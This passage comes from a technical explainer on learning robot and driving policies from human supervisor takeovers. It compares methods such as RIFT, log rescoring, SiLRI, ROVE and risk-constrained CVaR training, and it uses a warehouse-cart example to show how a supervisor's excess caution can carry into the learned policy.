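Suppose the prior policy goes fast 90% of the time, creeps 9% and stands still 1%, and the supervisor takes over at the usual rates of 60%, 5% and 0%, respectively. The most likely action is going fast if ω is above 0.24, creeping if it is between 0.023 and 0.24, and standing still if it is below 0.023. The takeovers contain no information about which ω is right. A fairly wide range of values worked in the lander experiments, but the takeovers there were mostly correct.

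A timid prior policy makes the problem worse. If it creeps 90% of the time and goes fast 9%, no value of ω makes going fast the most likely action, because the prior policy and the takeovers both favour creeping. Pronovost and colleagues tested a related case, a prior policy trained only to avoid takeovers. It landed in nearly half of its flights, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

RIFT provably never raises the takeover rate above that of the prior policy. This is reassuring when the supervisor is good, but a risk-averse supervisor also takes over during good driving, so fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean better driving.

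### Rescoring driving logs

Carmakers often can't train a policy on the road, but they have plenty of logs. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a driving model on 11,162 takeover segments from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Because drivers sometimes take over too late or for no good reason, the researchers didn't simply copy what the drivers did.

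For each moment, the researchers assemble more than 130 candidate paths for the next six seconds. The candidates are the driving model's 32 plans, three random variants of each, the recorded path, and five versions of the recorded path in which the driver's correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. A second model, the scorer, learns to rank them. In ordinary driving and after a takeover, it is trained to favour candidates close to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, that preference gets a tenth of the weight, and another term lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. They then retrain the driving model on the recorded paths, but in the six seconds before a takeover they substitute the top-scoring candidate if it beats the recorded path by a set margin.

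The researchers tested the models in 587 traffic scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model succeeded in 70.87% of them, a model trained to imitate the recordings in 75.30%, and the model trained with selective replacement in 81.60%. Selective replacement changed 34% of the paths in the six seconds before takeovers. When the researchers removed the time window and the margin, the share of changed paths rose to 78% and the success rate fell by about two percentage points.

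A run counted as a success if the car produced valid paths and hit nothing. Progress and speed didn't count, so a car that braked early and waited could still succeed. In one example, the retrained car brakes harder than the original and almost stops for a pedestrian whom the original car hits, which is clearly an improvement. But the overall score can't show whether the retrained car also brakes for pedestrians who are staying on the pavement.

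The method can pass a driver's caution on to the car in several ways. Its scorer treats every recorded path that leads into a takeover as undesirable, even if the driver was only uneasy. That path includes both the car's driving and the driver's response, so training lowers the score of both without determining which was wrong. Training then treats the driver's actions after the takeover as good examples and gives them full weight. Starting a correction earlier helps if the driver reacted late, but if the driver braked out of nervousness, the car may learn to brake needlessly up to 2.5 seconds sooner. The model's original plans are still among the candidates, and the scorer may rank them highest, but its training doesn't identify the takeovers where it should.

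A team could remove takeovers it suspects were unneeded before training the scorer. Zhou and colleagues' method looks for an unusual event before each takeover. It recognized 99.7% of harmless frames as harmless once the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres can cause a takeover. But a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, so a team using this assumption would also remove takeovers by drivers who had good reason to brake for something further ahead.

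### Judging corrections by their quality

Corrections vary in quality, and a policy can learn more from the good ones. SiLRI, the method that Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, developed, judges quality by consistency. A model fitted to demonstrations and corrections predicts the human's average action β(s) in each situation and the spread σ(s) around it. The policy π then maximizes the task reward, subject to

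‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ κσ(s) + c,

where κ is the number of dimensions of an action and c is a small allowance of 0.1. Where the human acts consistently, the policy has to stay close. Where the human's actions vary, as when hanging a decorative knot on a small hook, the reward has more influence.

On real robot arms, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, the established method that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. After an hour of training, it hung the knot every time, while HG-DAgger, which learns only by imitation, fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. SiLRI's policies also became faster than the human operators at inserting a USB plug and closing a bin. The reward subtracts 0.05 for every step, so training favors moving faster than the operator where the constraint allows it.

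A supervisor who consistently creeps restricts the policy more than one whose speed varies. Suppose the cart's full speed is 1 and its creeping speed is 0.5, so the squared distance between them is 0.25. Speed is the only dimension, so κ is 1. If the supervisor's speed has a spread of 0.02, the limit on squared distance is 0.12 and the cart has to stay slow. If the spread is 0.2, the limit is 0.3 and the cart can go fast.

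Fitting the model to corrections from several supervisors should help. Where supervisors slow down only because of their personal safety margins, their corrections would vary and loosen the limit, but nearly all of them would slow down for a box in the gap, so the limit would stay tight there. Caution that all the supervisors share would remain. Zhao and colleagues compared two operators, but the operators differed in skill rather than caution. In pushing a T-shaped block, SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two operators and HG-DAgger 63%, with only one training run per operator.

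*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, deals with corrections that begin badly. Before taking over a humanoid robot, the operator must match its posture in a motion-capture suit, and even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the robot's hand back. A policy trained on these takeovers with HG-DAgger did worse in both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. This is direct evidence that hesitation in corrections can reach a real robot's policy, although here the hesitation came from awkward controls rather than fear.

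ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator settles in, and a recovery stage, in which the task advances again. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a penalty of 500 applies at the end of the adaptation stage so that the operator's fumbling doesn't count as part of a good recovery. A value model then learns to estimate how good the outcome can be from each situation. Its squared error has weight τ when an outcome is better than the current estimate and 1 − τ when it is worse, so setting τ above one half shifts the estimate towards the better outcomes in the data. ROVE labels the 30% of actions that most improve this estimate as good. A correction outside that 30% doesn't get the label, whereas π∗0.6 labels every correction as good. ROVE then trains the policy on all the actions together with their labels.

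Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Where the penalty is applied seems to matter. Moving it to the start of the takeover, with other settings unchanged, lowered success at the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, although the difference is only three trials in 20.

ROVE's penalty also applies to unneeded takeovers. If the cart acts ten times a second, the 500-step penalty equals 50 seconds, well above the 15 seconds at which the cart starts to creep. The optimistic estimate can offset this because it gives more weight to the fast passes that the supervisor allowed, but it doesn't distinguish luck from skill. The table applies τ = 0.9 to the cart, first with the supervisor's takeovers and no scrapes, then with no takeovers and a scrape that adds 2,000 seconds.

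| | Fast, average | Slow, average | Fast, τ = 0.9 | Slow, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers cost 50 s each | 46 s | 22.5 s | 18.6 s | 20.3 s |
| Scrapes add 2,000 s | 30 s | 22 s | 12.2 s | 20.2 s |

In the first case, optimism leads the policy to choose the fast pass despite the nervous supervisor's takeovers. In the second, the policy also chooses the fast pass, even though creeping is better, because the optimistic estimate gives little weight to the rare scrape. Such an estimate suits tasks where failures come from poor actions that the policy can avoid, like missing a spot on a whiteboard. It is a bad choice where the same action usually works but occasionally causes serious harm.

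### Changing the supervisor's instructions

A team can also prevent some unneeded takeovers from entering the log. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake made policies dependent on help, so they wrote a protocol for their operators:

1. Take over fully for the first three to five attempts, and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it continue until time runs out.
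3. If it goes badly wrong twice at the same point, take over earlier on the next attempt, where the deviation begins.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The protocol is meant to give the robot room to explore, but it should also prevent some takeovers caused by nervousness. An operator who expects a failure has to see it happen twice before taking over, and often it won't happen. The log will then also include completed runs that a nervous supervisor would have cut short. Zhao and colleagues used the protocol with every method they tested, so they didn't measure its effect on caution. They also admit that operators can't follow it strictly.

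Waiting to take over is acceptable when failures do little harm. The robots in the study moved inside a bounded space, and a failed attempt usually meant starting again. At the warehouse gap, letting 100 fast passes run to the end saves about 820 seconds on average compared with creeping if a scrape adds 200 seconds. If a scrape adds 2,000 seconds, the fast passes take about 800 seconds longer than creeping, which may still be worthwhile to learn the true scrape rate. On a public road or beside a person, waiting for a failure "twice at the same point" could mean two injuries. In those settings, the supervisor should take over as early as they like, and the team should sort out the unneeded takeovers afterwards.

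Some instructions to supervisors are safe in any setting. One is to give back control promptly. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that overlong takeovers fill the data with behaviour the policy already knows and dilute the correction. If a cart records ten steps a second, each extra second of creeping beyond the gap adds ten more slow examples. Another is to use one button for "stop, I'm not sure" and a different one for "let me show you". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that protective withdrawals and demonstrations of recovery teach different things. A team that records which is which can exclude the withdrawals from imitation training.

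Another option is to leave ordinary takeovers to software. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, while a human remains as a safety backstop. This should reduce the human's influence on the data, unless the agent is trained to predict when a nervous human would step in. A drop in takeovers could mean that the policy has improved or that supervisors are letting more failures happen, whatever instructions they were given.

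### Training at a chosen level of risk

A team that has decided how much risk to accept can put that decision into the training objective instead of relying on takeovers to convey it. It can minimize CVaR, or it can set a limit on CVaR and minimize the average loss within that limit. At the gap, a policy that minimizes CVaR at 5% always creeps and averages 20.2 seconds. If the team instead requires only that CVaR stay below 40 seconds, the cart can go fast on 47% of passes, and the average falls to 16.3 seconds.

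Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot with such a constraint. They maximized the average total reward while requiring a minimum average over the worst α share of runs. They argue that this also learns more efficiently than optimizing the worst runs alone, which makes little use of successful runs. They trained several policies in simulation with different values of α, then had an algorithm try them on the robot and favour whichever earned the most reward. Their approach achieved nearly twice the average and worst-case performance of an ordinary policy under disturbances absent from training, and it found the best α for new terrain within two minutes.

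Two details would need to change for the warehouse. Zeng and Dixit's minimum rises with the policy's recent performance, but a limit on harm must stay where the team set it. Choosing α by trial also works for stumbles because a walking robot stumbles often. In a two-minute trial, the cart would make ten fast passes with a 90% chance of no scrape, so the trial would favour speed however bad a scrape is.

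Risk-averse training doesn't have to make a policy overly cautious. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a simulated underwater robot trained with a mildly risk-averse objective earned 10% more reward on average than a risk-neutral one, and its bad outcomes were 4.5% less spread out. A hand-written cautious rule lost almost half the reward. A perfectly trained risk-neutral policy would have the highest average by definition, so the gain must reflect better learning or chance. The comparison still suggests that a policy should learn where caution helps rather than be cautious everywhere.

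Some methods learn the whole distribution of outcomes for each action, which lets a team choose α after training. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes versions that adjust α during operation, including one that becomes more cautious as obstacles get closer. Like a supervisor's private safety margin, that rule doesn't account for how much harm a collision would do. Teams should also measure CVaR on complete runs, because computing it step by step is unreliable. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), one established step-by-step method can return a policy whose true CVaR differs from the value it calculated.

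Once the objective includes a risk attitude, the team should remove the takeover penalty, or the objective will count the same caution twice. Suppose the team chooses CVaR at 25%, which scores a fast pass at 18 seconds and a slow one at 20.8, so the cart goes fast. It also goes fast if the team uses the average instead of CVaR and adds a takeover penalty of 10 seconds. With both CVaR and the penalty, the fast pass scores 24 seconds and the slow one 21.3, so the cart goes slowly.

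### Choosing by what the trainer has

| What the trainer has | A reasonable method | How caution can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| A task reward that includes the harms, and a safe place to practise | Q-OIL or SiLRI | A bonus that never fades, or a very consistent supervisor |
| A good prior policy but no reward | RIFT, with suspect takeovers removed | Takeovers that forbid the best policy |
| A simulator with realistic harm rates | Training within a chosen limit on risk | A limit set by the most nervous person in the room |
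| Only logs | Selective replacement, as in the driving study | Unneeded takeovers counted as evidence of bad driving |

Many teams have more than one of these, and the warehouse has almost all of them. It can measure delays and repair costs, its prior policy already goes fast, and it has a simulator that it can check against completed passes. It should train in the simulator on the measured delays and repair costs, within its scrape limit, and use the takeovers mainly to choose which situations to simulate. The supervisor's 30 takeovers for boxes in the gap are useful for this even if the policy never imitates them. A person needs to review the ten takeovers that the simulator couldn't reproduce, and until then the cart should keep creeping in similar places.

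Teams should improve a weak prior policy with better demonstrations before using RIFT. If their reward measures only success, they should first add a penalty for harm, because a method that relies on the reward will otherwise treat all caution as unnecessary.

Teams that have only logs are in the hardest position and should check whether the logs contain completed runs like the ones supervisors stopped. In the warehouse, the supervisor allowed 40 of the 100 fast passes, so a method that rescores or reweights the data can at least compare those with the slow ones. If the supervisor had stopped all 100, no training method could supply the missing evidence, and the team would have to run some fast passes, perhaps between padded shelves.
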